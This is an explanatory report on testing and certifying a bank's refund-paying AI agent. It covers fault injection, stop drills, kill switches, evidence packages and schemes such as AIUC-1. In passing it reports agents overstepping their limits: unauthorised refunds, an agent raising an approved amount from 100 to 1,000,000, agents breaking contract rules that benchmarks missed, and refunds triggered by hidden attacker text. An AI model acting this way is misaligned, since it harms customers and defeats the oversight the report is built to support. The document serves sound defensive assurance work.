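The checker found no returned decisions missing from the chain, no duplicate records and no records without a request. All 70 chains passed verification. The median recovery time was one second, and the longest was five seconds.

Shaw then ran the weakened version, in which the database confirmed each save before the data had reached the disk, and killed the database in five further runs. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. Every shortened chain still verified, but the outside checker caught all seven losses.

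None of the 125,112 decisions went missing, but almost all of them were made when nothing was about to be lost, so the result is weaker evidence than it may appear. Shaw considers the fault the right unit to count, and most types of fault occurred only five times. Five trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 65 fault runs lowers that bound to about 4.5%, but this assumes that every fault is equally dangerous.

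Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker, and ran everything on one laptop that was also in ordinary use. The faults came one at a time, the operators were honest, and nobody cut the power. The weakened version tested the checker on only the first of the five properties. No test request was one that a fail-closed agent's rules would deny, so the results don't show whether a forbidden refund would still be blocked during a fault.

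The bank's own settings could also undo the protection. Oathpost's default is "open with alert", so even an agent that enforces policy fails open unless somebody changes the setting. With that default, the refund agent would keep paying refunds during a database outage and leave gap markers. The bank should therefore run its fault tests with the same settings as the live system.

### Why "recorded" does not mean "ran"

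For the 287 unanswered requests in the chain, Oathpost saved a decision but could not deliver it. Most occurred when the database was slow, frozen or cut off, and the save finished after the client had stopped waiting. In one further case, the database saved an "allow" but crashed before confirming it, so Oathpost refused a request that the chain shows as allowed.

The 4,548 late decisions (3.6% of all decisions) reached the client after the two-second deadline, when the client library would already have applied the fail mode. Nearly half came from the cache failures. For fail-open agents, Oathpost decides without the cache, but it first waits one second for each lookup to time out.

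Suppose the payment function requests permission for the 80-dollar refund at 10:02:17, times out at 10:02:19 and sends the complaint to staff. Oathpost saves "allow" at 10:02:21. An employee later pays the customer by hand. An auditor who counts every "allow" as a payment would record 160 dollars, although the bank paid only 80. The bank prevents this mistake by recording the result of each payment in a separate entry.

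Shaw tested the fail mode separately by making 17,810 calls through the client library while killing the database, the decision point or the cache. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow". When the cache was killed, however, 65 fail-open calls had both a decision and a gap marker, so anyone adding up governed and ungoverned actions would count them twice. Shaw suggests that the client send its deadline with each request, so that Oathpost can refuse requests whose deadline has passed, and that each gap marker refer to the decision the client abandoned. The version Shaw tested included neither remedy.

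### What complete records cost

Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. Across five repetitions, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within half a second.

The refund agent needs far less than that. Suppose it makes six checked calls per complaint, and a fifth of the day's 2,000 complaints arrive in the busiest hour. The peak load is then

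400 × 6 / 3,600 ≈ 0.67 decisions a second

Oathpost keeps one chain per customer organisation, so all the bank's agents would share its capacity. About 88 agents as busy as this one would use up the median capacity, and about 29 would use up the capacity measured in the worst repetition.

The refund agent is more likely to reach the limit after an outage. A backlog of 1,700 complaints would need 10,200 decisions, which take about three minutes at 58.5 a second. If the bank released the whole backlog at once, Oathpost would admit 64 requests and refuse the rest until places became free. The bank's rule would then send many of those complaints to the staff queue, as if the check were still down. The bank should release the backlog at a steady rate and include this step in its recovery test.

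The limit comes from a lock that allows only one write to the chain at a time. Each write holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds, only about 2.5 of which are spent waiting for the disk. Shaw attributes much of the rest to four exchanges between Oathpost and its database, and estimates that adding three milliseconds to each would roughly halve the capacity. In the slower of the two slow-database tests, each exchange took an extra half second. Four such delays use up the whole two-second deadline, so the bank's payments would stop even though no component had crashed.

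Disk speed accounted for much more of the slowdown in another prototype. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured a recorder that can answer either before or after it saves each decision to disk. On an Apple computer with four worker threads, it handled 27,193 requests a second when it answered first and about 242 when it saved first. Saving first also raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not raise the save-first rate, because they only waited longer for their turn. The bank can't assume its own system would match either study's figures, but a 16-millisecond delay would not justify leaving a refund unrecorded.

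Beshane notes that no queue or cryptographic proof removes the trade-off between a fast answer and a record that survives a crash. The recorder therefore issues a signed receipt showing whether the save finished, so that the payment function can reject an unsaved decision. Beshane tested the speed of single components, whereas Shaw measured what happened when the surrounding services failed.

### What other crash tests found

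A crash test can miss data loss, depending on how the tester causes the crash. Shaw reports that the developer of Tracekit, another recorder for agents, killed its process 30 times in each mode and lost nothing, but acknowledged that this can't test what a delayed save would lose. When a process dies, the operating system still holds the data it received from that process, but a power cut can destroy that data too. To find out how much it would lose in a power cut, the bank would have to switch off a test machine abruptly.

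In *Janus*, Arslan (2026) tested a system that records each step of an agent's work before the step may take effect. Arslan killed the coordinating program 144 times within one process and 81 times through a separate service, and each interrupted task ended as it would have without the crash. In another test, the log writer was killed and recovered 81,033 times over 72 hours without damaging the log.

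Switching to a backup copy went less well. When Arslan killed the main server and promoted its copy, service returned in 185 milliseconds, but one in 40 acknowledged writes was missing. The remaining log still passed verification. Shaw produced the same kind of loss on purpose, but this one occurred in a system designed to save records first. A bank that keeps a standby copy of its log should test the switch as well as the restart.

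Janus also had a serious fault that no crash test would reveal: after a person approved an amount of 100, the agent could change it to 1,000,000 under the same approval. Janus had passed every check defined in its own build, and Arslan found the problem only while designing an experiment with a real model. Fault injection tests how controls behave when something breaks, so the bank also needs testers who try to misuse controls that are working.

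Shaw and Arslan mostly examined the record, while Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, examined whether the action happened once, twice or not at all. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems, using stored model outputs and a test target that kept its own list of changes. The trials covered ten kinds of fault, including crashes just before and just after an action, lost responses, and pauses or hard stops.

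| | Simpler versions | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or duplicate request | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Action repeated after a lost or late response | 66 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The full version gives every action a fixed reference, which the target uses to recognise repeats. It also records each action before attempting it, and after a crash it checks with the target whether the action took place. When Xu switched off only this check, no action happened twice, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The refund agent would likewise have to check the ledger before it could tell a customer whether an interrupted payment went out.

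The simpler versions never repeated one type of action, a change to a case's status that took effect only if the case was still in the expected state. The bank's rule against refunding more than the outstanding part of a charge works the same way if each payment updates the ledger before the next check.

These safeguards slowed Xu's system to about a seventh of its fail-open speed. Refusing unauthorised actions did not measurably slow it, so most of the slowdown came from the durable records and recovery. When Xu made the evidence store fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved because the system does not mark actions complete without evidence. The bank would need staff to settle such cases. The tests involved alerts and tickets, not real payments.

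### A fault matrix for the refund agent

The bank can now write its own tests. Four faults cover the model, the data, the staff and the stop command:

| Fault and how to cause it | Expected while it lasts | Expected after repair | Weakened version the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outage: block the connection to the model's host during 50 open complaints | No new refund; unfinished cases go to staff; new ones use the old web form | The agent restarts only after a manager approves; staff keep the cases they received | Software that silently switches to another model |
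| Stale data: freeze the transaction feed for two hours | Refunds stop once the data is an hour old | The system checks every waiting case against fresh data | A payment check with no age limit |
| Lost handover: drop the message to staff, or let nobody answer it | No payment; an alert after 15 minutes | The case appears in the queue exactly once | Software that treats silence as approval |
| Stop in mid-payment: send the stop command just before the money leaves, and in another run just after | No new payment starts; the one in progress ends as paid, unpaid or unknown | Staff settle each unknown from the ledger; no customer receives the money twice | Software that retries under a new reference |

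The switch to another model creates a different deployment, and the bank has no evidence about how that deployment behaves, even though customers would notice no interruption.

The bank should not expect the model to notice stale data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded the responses of real tools, then reran agents with a fault in one of the tools. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, as the agents confidently used wrong data. For the weakest agent, retrying raised the success rate on timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%. No remedy helped it with stale data, where it still passed only three or four cases in ten.

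The age check belongs in the payment software, but old data would pass the one-hour limit if a faulty feed stamped it with the current time. To catch this, the bank can add a small test transaction every five minutes and stop payments when the newest one doesn't appear in the feed.

A larger model is not necessarily better at handling broken tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two sizes of the gpt-oss model with three kinds of agent software. Under a mix of mostly permanent faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, and the choice of agent software made more difference than model size.

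The handover test needs to specify what happens when no human responds. In one of Arslan's crash scenarios, the deadline for a human approval expires, and Janus then allows the system to answer with a refusal. The refund agent should do the same, and a supervisor should get an alert that the case is still waiting.

Stopping the agent at random moments is an inefficient way to test interrupted payments. In Shaw's weakened version, all seven lost decisions fell within a 77-millisecond window around the crash. If a refund takes two seconds and has one dangerous window of that length, a random stop hits it about 4% of the time. The bank would need 77 random stops for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. It is better to build marked stopping points into the test version, as Xu did, and stop the agent several times at each.

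### Stop drills and the October 2026 practices

A stop command also depends on somebody deciding to use it. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) notes that this especially means models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, so the bank can use them as a checklist, although they were not written for a refund service.

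They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed, so a refund caused by the dishonest shop owner's hidden text would not primarily be a control incident. Staff will rarely know the cause in the first ten minutes, so the bank needs the same stop procedure for both cases.

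The agencies recommend mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, written responses to defined scenarios, and regular drills. The mechanism that stops an agent should not depend on the component that may have failed. Oathpost, for instance, keeps its kill switches in the same database as its records. As Shaw describes the design, a fail-open agent would keep acting during a database outage even if an operator had already switched it off, because the library would get no answer and let each call run. The bank should therefore be able to block the agent at the payment function, and should test that block with the decision point frozen.

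In a drill, a test copy of the agent might start refunding $499 on every complaint, at a time the staff don't know in advance. Suppose the staff notice after four minutes and take another 25 to find someone with authority to stop the agent, and the last payment goes out 30 seconds after the stop command. The software accounts for less than 2% of the delay, so giving the shift supervisor authority to stop the agent would shorten it far more than a faster switch. The agencies also recommend validating the monitors, so in some drills the bank should disable the first alert and see whether anyone still notices the refunds.

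Under the practices, the organisation should verify and strengthen containment before it lets the agent resume. Restoring everything to its previous state would not be enough, since the agent has already got past those controls. If the agent exceeded its limit through an unguarded payment route, the bank should close the route and repeat the attack on the test copy before approving the restart. Staff should save the logs and the agent's configuration before any repair changes them, because the practices include collecting and analysing evidence as part of the response.

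For reporting, the agencies list coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. They also want organisations to set criteria for near-misses and give outsiders a way to report problems. The bank's drill should therefore continue after the agent has stopped, until staff have listed the affected customers, drafted the notices and identified who must send them. It should also include a customer who calls about a strange refund before any alarm sounds, to test whether the call reaches someone who can stop the agent.

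## Assembling the baseline evidence package

By now the bank has a written claim, a rulebook, test scores and drill results, but different teams hold them in different systems. The risk committee that must approve the refund agent, a bank examiner and a business customer cannot each repeat all that work. An evidence package gathers the material so they can check a bounded claim about the agent without relying on the builder's word.

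*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing for agents, found that neither the research in its field nor regulatory guidance specifies a standard evidence bundle. The most detailed proposal for finance comes from Hsu and colleagues, who divide the material into a short Agent Reliability Profile for people to read and a larger Profile Package that supports it.

### What the package contains

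The refund agent's package might hold the following, in this order. The results are invented.

| Item | Refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Pays up to 500 dollars alone on retail card complaints, within the stated actions and controls |
| System inventory | Versions and fingerprints of the model, prompt, software, tools and rulebook; the model's host; the named owner |
| Settings | What each live credential permits; the 500-dollar and 20,000-dollar caps; deadlines; what happens when a check gives no answer |
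| Test plan and results | 1,000 complaints, the pass marks set beforehand, and every run, including abandoned ones |
| Failure tests | Expected and actual result for each fault, and the weakened version that each test caught |
| Open findings | Staff missed 10 of 50 planted errors; revocation took 14 minutes instead of 6.5 |
| Exclusions | Loans, business customers, complaints in other languages, fairness |
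| Expiry | 31 December, or earlier if a listed change occurs |
| Signatures | The manager in card services, and whoever ran the tests |

Builders have the most reason to leave out the open findings and the exclusions. Hsu and colleagues require both, along with any risks the institution has accepted. In their worked examples, the statement of what the claim excludes is longer than the claim.

The Profile refers to each supporting file by its cryptographic fingerprint. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), another proposed format, also fingerprints the whole bundle, which fixes what the approver had when making the decision. A fingerprint doesn't show that the contents are true. A committee member can learn more by picking one line of the summary, such as the daily cap, and tracing it to the setting and the test behind it.

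### Marking the source of each entry

"The daily cap is 20,000 dollars" could be a test result, a live setting, a sentence in a policy or somebody's recollection. Hsu and colleagues therefore attach one of five source types to every important field:

| Source | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Measured | The payment function refused 501 dollars in all 200 attempts |
| Read from settings | The live daily cap is 20,000 dollars |
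| Taken from a document | The refunds policy requires staff to review larger refunds |
| Attested by a person | The owner states that no other team uses the refunds account |
| Absent | Nobody has tested complaints written in Spanish |

The last type matters because readers may take a blank field to mean that there is no problem.

Sources can also disagree, as when the bank's policy gives the agent read-only access to customer records but the agent's live credential can also change addresses. The package should show both values with their sources, and list the conflict as an open finding with an owner and a deadline. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a Profile compiled without tests records such a conflict, and a tested Profile establishes what the credential can do. The bank would try to change a test customer's address with the credential. If the change goes through, the bank must remove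 the permission and test again, or rewrite the claim of read-only access.

Even a genuine measurement supports only some conclusions. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for evidence about engineering releases:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

An item of evidence counts only towards properties that it is offered to prove and that its kind of source can establish. For example, a software test can establish that the cap works, and a manager's signature can establish that the manager authorised it, but neither can establish both. In the strict version of the design, the software rejects any item offered as proof of more than its source can establish. Koch's published code follows these rules in scripted scenarios, but this is not evidence that the rules make releases safer.

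### Three levels and a separate flag

Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance by who tested the agent:

| Level | What happens | What the bank can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The bank compiles its documents and settings; nothing runs | This is what it believes it has deployed |
| 2, Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the conditions it tested |
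| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests there | The same, tested by an outsider |

A separate comparability flag means that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time. Results from that environment can be compared between banks. The flag does not raise the level, because the shared environment lacks this bank's credentials, data and staff.

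The level can differ between the four axes of the claim: autonomy, domain, actions and controls. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L_headline = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose the bank has tested the autonomy and domain claims itself, an outside assessor has verified the permitted actions, and the evidence for the controls consists only of documents. The levels are 2, 2, 3 and 1, so the headline is

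min{2, 2, 3, 1} = 1

The average is 2, which would suggest that the bank had tested its controls. An assessor's finding that the agent can make only permitted payments doesn't show that the daily cap works. The Profile still shows all four levels, so a reader who cares mostly about permitted actions can see the 3. The rule also affects where the bank should spend its money. Testing the controls would raise the headline to 2, whereas hiring an assessor to verify the domain would leave it at 1.

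A high level means the evidence is good, but the agent may still be unsafe. The assessor runs the same tests as the bank, so if those tests miss the most important failure, the assessor will miss it too. On the autonomy axis, even an assessor needs the bank's own approval logs to tell whether staff read what they approve. Hsu and colleagues consider all three levels feasible today, but they have not settled who qualifies as an independent assessor, and they plan to build the shared environment last.

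### Floors and averages

A system must meet each floor regardless of its average score, because a good average can hide a serious breach. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, rechecked 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent against 20 rules taken from its instructions. One rule forbade the agent from restoring a phone line once a record had shown that the line's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied. The benchmark had scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

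Averaging over the rules would also hide the problem. Excluding one formatting rule, Huang's counts give 3,467 cases in which a rule applied to a run, and the agent complied in 84% of them. If it had never broken the ended-contract rule, the figure would have been 85%. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but an average would still hide a rare, serious breach.

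The bank should set its floors before testing and check them before it calculates any score. For the refund agent they might be:

- No payment goes to any card except the one that made the purchase.
- No refund above 500 dollars goes out without a staff decision.
- No payment goes out while the limit check is down.
- The agent stops on at least 95% of test complaints that fall outside its domain.

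The bank also has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a failure. Hsu and colleagues' example floor for a coding agent forbids even attempted catastrophic actions, so the agent fails even if the software blocks the attempt. The first three floors above cover only completed payments, so the package should also report how often the model attempted a forbidden one.

An agent can meet a badly worded floor without achieving its purpose. Another telecom rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and the agent did so in all 181 runs where the rule applied. In one of them, it checked twice, told the customer there was plenty of data left, and sold the top-up anyway. A refund floor that only requires the agent to look up the charge before paying would be equally weak. The bank should require the record to show a duplicate or incorrect charge.

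Good task results do not limit the rate of rule-breaking either. Huang gives the missing term:

P(rule broken) ≤ u + b

Here u is an upper limit on the rate of failed tasks, and b is an upper limit on the rate of tasks that succeed while breaking a rule. If the bank has shown that u is 2% and b is 1%, the agent breaks rules in at most 3% of tasks. If the bank has never measured b, a low failure rate alone gives no useful limit on how often the agent breaks rules.

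### From evidence to argument

An assurance case connects a bounded claim to the arguments, assumptions and evidence that support it. It includes the reasons for thinking that the tests are the right ones and that there are enough of them, which passing results alone do not show. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, recommends that the top claim identify the versions, tasks, operating domain, authority and acceptable risk.

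The simplest form is a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a shift towards graphs, such as the widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), because they can show more complicated dependencies. GSN also has elements for context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond for an unfinished line of argument, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains. One branch for the refund agent, written out in words, might be:

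- Claim: the agent cannot pay more than 500 dollars on one complaint without a staff decision.
- Context: the deployment in the inventory, with version 31 of the rulebook, until 31 December.
- Argument: the agent can take money from the refunds account only through the payment function, which enforces the limit both in normal use and during faults.
  - No other route exists. Evidence: the live list of credentials for the account, and a month in which every payment matched an "allow" decision or an employee's approval.
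  - The function enforces the limit. Evidence: it refused 501 dollars, and sent three 400-dollar refunds on a 1,200-dollar charge to staff.
  - The limit holds during faults. Evidence: the agent paid nothing while the limit check was stopped, slow or frozen, and the same test caught a version that pays when the check doesn't answer.
- Assumption: the bank's record of the disputed charge is correct.
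- Unfinished: nobody has tested two requests on the same complaint arriving at the same moment.

Once the argument is written down, a reader can look for gaps in it. If a staff tool also accepts the agent's credential, the claim is false even though every test of the payment function passed. The unfinished line also matters, because two $300 refunds on a $500 charge might both pass before the ledger updates. Huang sorts requirements into established, addressed but not established, and unaddressed. This claim is addressed but not established until the bank runs the missing test.

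Several pieces of evidence may also share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. In Huang's study, a monitor that had learned from the benchmark's scores flagged 161 of the runs that the benchmark marked as failed, against 93 expected if the two were independent. Despite this apparently strong confirmation, the monitor caught none of the 30 ended-contract breaches because it had the same blind spot as the benchmark. Similarly, if the bank's payment tests and its monthly matching rely on the same faulty ledger, both could be wrong.

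### Other formats in use

The technical documentation the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems covers system architecture, training data, validation procedures and performance monitoring, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor. The provider writes this documentation about the system it supplies, so it may not cover the credentials, caps and staff queue the bank adds.

Machine-readable control records are closer to the bank's settings and test results. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a NIST format, records each control, the planned test, the result and any repair still to do. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 fields for AI, including one for the justification of each threshold. The team tried the format on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 records. Four of five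 checks passed. The fifth, on age, compared how often different age groups received the favourable outcome, and the ratio was 0.286, below the required 0.50. The software recorded the failure and opened a repair item, which stayed open because the team's correction addressed only gender.

The example also shows why a reader needs the underlying data. The gender check passed with a ratio of 0.818 against a threshold of 0.80, but the breakdown by group gives a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. An examiner would have to ask which data each figure came from.

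According to the OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), FedRAMP, the US programme for federal cloud services, received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022, made a "fresh start" in 2024, shut the work down in 2025 and left it to industry in 2026. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe OSCAL as mandatory at FedRAMP, but this history suggests its status is less settled. FedRAMP now publishes its own data formats for some records. Its *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the independent findings, the provider's replies, and the version, date and source of the last update. These records cover the security of cloud services, not the behaviour of agents.

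The bank can reuse these formats for parts of its package: a software bill of materials for the inventory, OSCAL for the control results and GSN for the argument. But as Koch points out, a list of components does not authorise anyone to use the assembled system.

### How a package can mislead

The evidence may come from a different version of the system than the one deployed. Tuan and Sanyal observe that evaluation frameworks rarely tie their results cryptographically to a specific version of an agent. If the bank tested version 31 of its rulebook and then deployed version 32, the test results could all be genuine but not apply to the deployed version. Software can detect this mismatch by comparing the cryptographic fingerprints in the results with those of the live system.

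Adding a control after testing causes a subtler mismatch. Huang replayed the telecom runs through a check that blocks forbidden restorations, and it rejected all 30. The replay supports the claim that a system with the check would not restore those lines, but it does not show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the recorded runs continued as if the restoration had succeeded. If the bank adds its payment cap after testing the agent, it has to rerun the agent with the cap in place.

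Builders may also choose tests they expect to pass. To limit this, the bank can sample complaints at random, report every run, and let its audit team add cases the builders have not seen. Koch would also freeze the criteria once testing begins. Using different methods also helps. The telecom benchmark failed 231 of the 456 runs, and Huang's three additional methods raised the number flagged to 407. The other 49 runs may still contain faults that none of the methods were designed to detect.

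If the stop command worked in two drills and failed in the third, a summary that records only whether it has ever passed will hide the failure. Under Koch's rule, a claim fails if any of its supporting evidence shows a failure or an error, even when other evidence passes.

A package can also look thorough just because it contains many documents. Readers can easily spot this by using the source types to count how many entries about controls rest on measurements. Hsu and colleagues will judge their scheme's testing stage partly by whether institutions are surprised to learn from it that some of their controls exist only on paper and some permissions are broader than policy allows.

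### Expiry and reissue

If a package has no expiry date, people may keep relying on it long after the system has changed. The refund agent's package expires after a month, or sooner if a change on its list occurs. FedRAMP's certification rules set comparable limits for cloud services, requiring an applicant's package to show the service's status as verified by the provider within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026). An assessor may update an out-of-date independent assessment by reviewing only what has changed, unless the assessment is more than nine months old. FedScoop reports that providers must also keep their packages current "using automation as changes occur".

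Suppose the supplier changes the refund agent's model on 12 December. The bank suspends the package, and the agent only drafts refunds for staff until the bank has retested it. The direct tests of the payment function never involved the model, so their results still stand. The bank must repeat the complaint tests and the tests of how the agent responds to a refusal. It should also repeat any test whose result might have depended on the model, because Koch does not accept unknown dependencies as evidence that nothing relevant has changed. The bank then issues a new package and keeps the old one, since an auditor may ask what evidence supported the refunds of early December.

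Hsu and colleagues also raise the possibility of automatically revoking a Profile after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with new information. This guards against unnoticed changes, but staff could end up signing the renewal each month without checking anything. The bank can prevent this by requiring a new reading of the live settings for each renewal.

### The cost for small institutions

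If each monthly reissue takes three days of staff time, one agent requires 36 days a year and ten require 360, which is more than one full-time employee works in a year. A large bank can staff that, but a small one may conclude that it must either do without agents or run them without evidence.

FedRAMP faced this objection when it proposed machine-readable packages for services under its older certification route. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), a significant majority of the comments expressed deep concern about complexity, and nearly all commenters wanted more time. FedRAMP lengthened the deadlines and limited the full requirement to the highest security class, keeping a lighter, text-based requirement for the other classes.

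ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) reports that the EU has extended the option of simplified technical documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than 150 million euros in turnover. ACT is a trade association that lobbied for the change. The outside bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept the simplified documentation.

Hsu and colleagues offer three replies. Software can compile most of a Level 1 Profile from existing documents and settings. A bank that builds its agents on a shared platform can have the platform verified once at Level 3 and give most of those agents inexpensive Level 1 Profiles. Shared benchmarks might also help banks that cannot afford their own evaluations, although benchmarking is the most expensive evidence to produce. These savings are still predictions. The plan includes measuring the effort, and allows for stopping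 if Profiles prove expensive without economies of scale or don't help anyone make decisions.

The replies address the cost of compiling evidence better than the cost of testing, because a small bank still has to test its own credentials and staff queue. If it can't afford those tests, it can make a narrower claim about the system. For an agent that drafts refunds and has no payment credential, the bank needs no evidence about payment caps, double payments or stopping a payment halfway, but it still has to show that staff read the drafts before paying.

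## How certification differs from an evidence package

A business customer who wants to know whether the refund agent is under control may not have time to read an evidence package. A certificate is much shorter and comes from someone other than the bank. But it leaves out most of what the package contains, and it may cover something other than the agent, such as the bank's management procedures.

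### What the terms mean

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines the main terms. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. It includes tests, inspections and audits, whoever carries them out, so much of the refund agent's package is already conformity assessment.

The bank's own tests are first-party assessments, even if a consultant runs them under the bank's control. Tests by a business customer would be second-party, because the customer has an interest in using the service. A third party must be independent of the bank and have no such interest.

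An attestation is a formal statement that the requirements are met, and its name depends on who issues it and about what:

- A declaration is a first-party attestation, such as a signed statement by the manager in card services that the agent meets its floors.
- Certification is a third-party attestation about a product, service, organisation or other object.
- Accreditation is a third-party attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent. It concerns the certifier, not the agent.

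Two more terms come from public administration. Authorisation to operate is a named official's decision to accept the remaining risk and let a system run. Supervision is a public authority's continuing oversight of an institution, with the power to demand changes.

An assessment can find that a system fails a requirement, but an attestation reports only success. The refund agent's evidence package records that staff missed 10 of 50 planted errors. A certifier might include this result in a detailed report, but a reader who sees only the certificate would not learn of it.

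Sources also differ in how they use "validated" and "verified". Hsu and colleagues distinguish the terms by whether the bank or an outsider ran the tests. ISO/IEC use validation for claims about a future use and verification for claims about past events or results, whoever does the checking.

| | Evidence package | Certificate | Authorisation | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Each reader | An independent body | A named official | A public authority |
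| Against what? | The bank's stated claim and floors | A published standard | The risk the organisation will accept | Law and official expectations |
| About what? | One deployment | Whatever the standard covers | One system in its setting | The institution |
| For how long? | A month, or until a listed change | A period set by the scheme, often years | Until a set date or a major change | Continuously |
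| Legal effect | None by itself | None by itself, unless a law or contract provides for it | Permission to run the system | Orders and penalties |
| Who answers for an error? | The bank | The bank; the certifier answers only for its own work | The official and the organisation | The bank |

ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. If a bank's certified refund agent paid the wrong person, the customer would still turn to the bank.

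### Management systems and security products

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether the bank assesses the risks of new AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue 42001 certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025).

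Hsu and colleagues call ISO/IEC 42001 the closest existing regime to certifiability, but point out that it does not certify the behaviour of any particular agent. Suppose the bank's risk committee reviews and approves a daily cap of 20,000 dollars, and a programmer then leaves the cap out of the live software. The auditor might discover this by sampling the refund agent, but the certificate would not depend on a test of that cap. The certificate is useful evidence about whether the bank is likely to notice and correct such mistakes.

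Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, comes closer to testing a specific product. The developer or sponsor writes a security target, which identifies the product, its claimed security functions, the threats and the assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then evaluates the product against that document.

The scheme's seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory examines the product and its development, not how much protection the product gives. If the bank's security target for its payment function covered only payment logging, even an EAL7 result would provide no evidence about the 500-dollar limit. An EAL2 evaluation of the limit would be more useful to the risk committee.

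Hsu and colleagues cite these levels as a precedent for their own three because, in both schemes, the form of the claim stays the same while the rigour of the evidence varies. In either scheme, a reader has to check the claim to understand what a level means.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard written for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 version, which accompanied AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

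The company's response includes a hypothetical case similar to the bank's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The auditor looks for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and records of tool calls. An outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions beyond its scope. The standard requires these tests at least every three months.

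The standard lists controls that an organisation "should" have and, for many requirements, others that it "may" have. Several of the bank's most important safeguards are only in the "may" lists.

| What the bank needs | Controls that AIUC-1 expects | Controls that it makes optional |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Access to data limited by task and role | A unique cryptographic identity for each agent |
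| Policy | Approved tools only, checked inputs, transaction caps | Human approval of sensitive actions; a separate policy check before a tool call runs |
| Audit | Logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs | The full chain of tool calls and approvals; tamper-evident logs |
| Reproducibility | Quarterly outside tests | None on replaying a decision |
| Fail-secure design | Written plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and invented facts | Ways for users to pause or stop the agent |

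None of the 51 requirements specifies what the agent must do when its policy check or log store stops working. An agent that makes payments whenever its limit check fails to respond could therefore be certified, unless an assessor thought to disable the check during testing. AIUC's advice to the FSB goes further than its standard, recommending that staff be able to move an agent to a safe state and that institutions test whether this works.

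External auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), as does the assessment firm Schellman, which describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. The process typically takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the applicant's controls and then help the applicant close them.

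The security executive Lenny Zeltser questions the arrangement behind AIUC-1 certification in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. The applicant decides what counts as the agent and chooses the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

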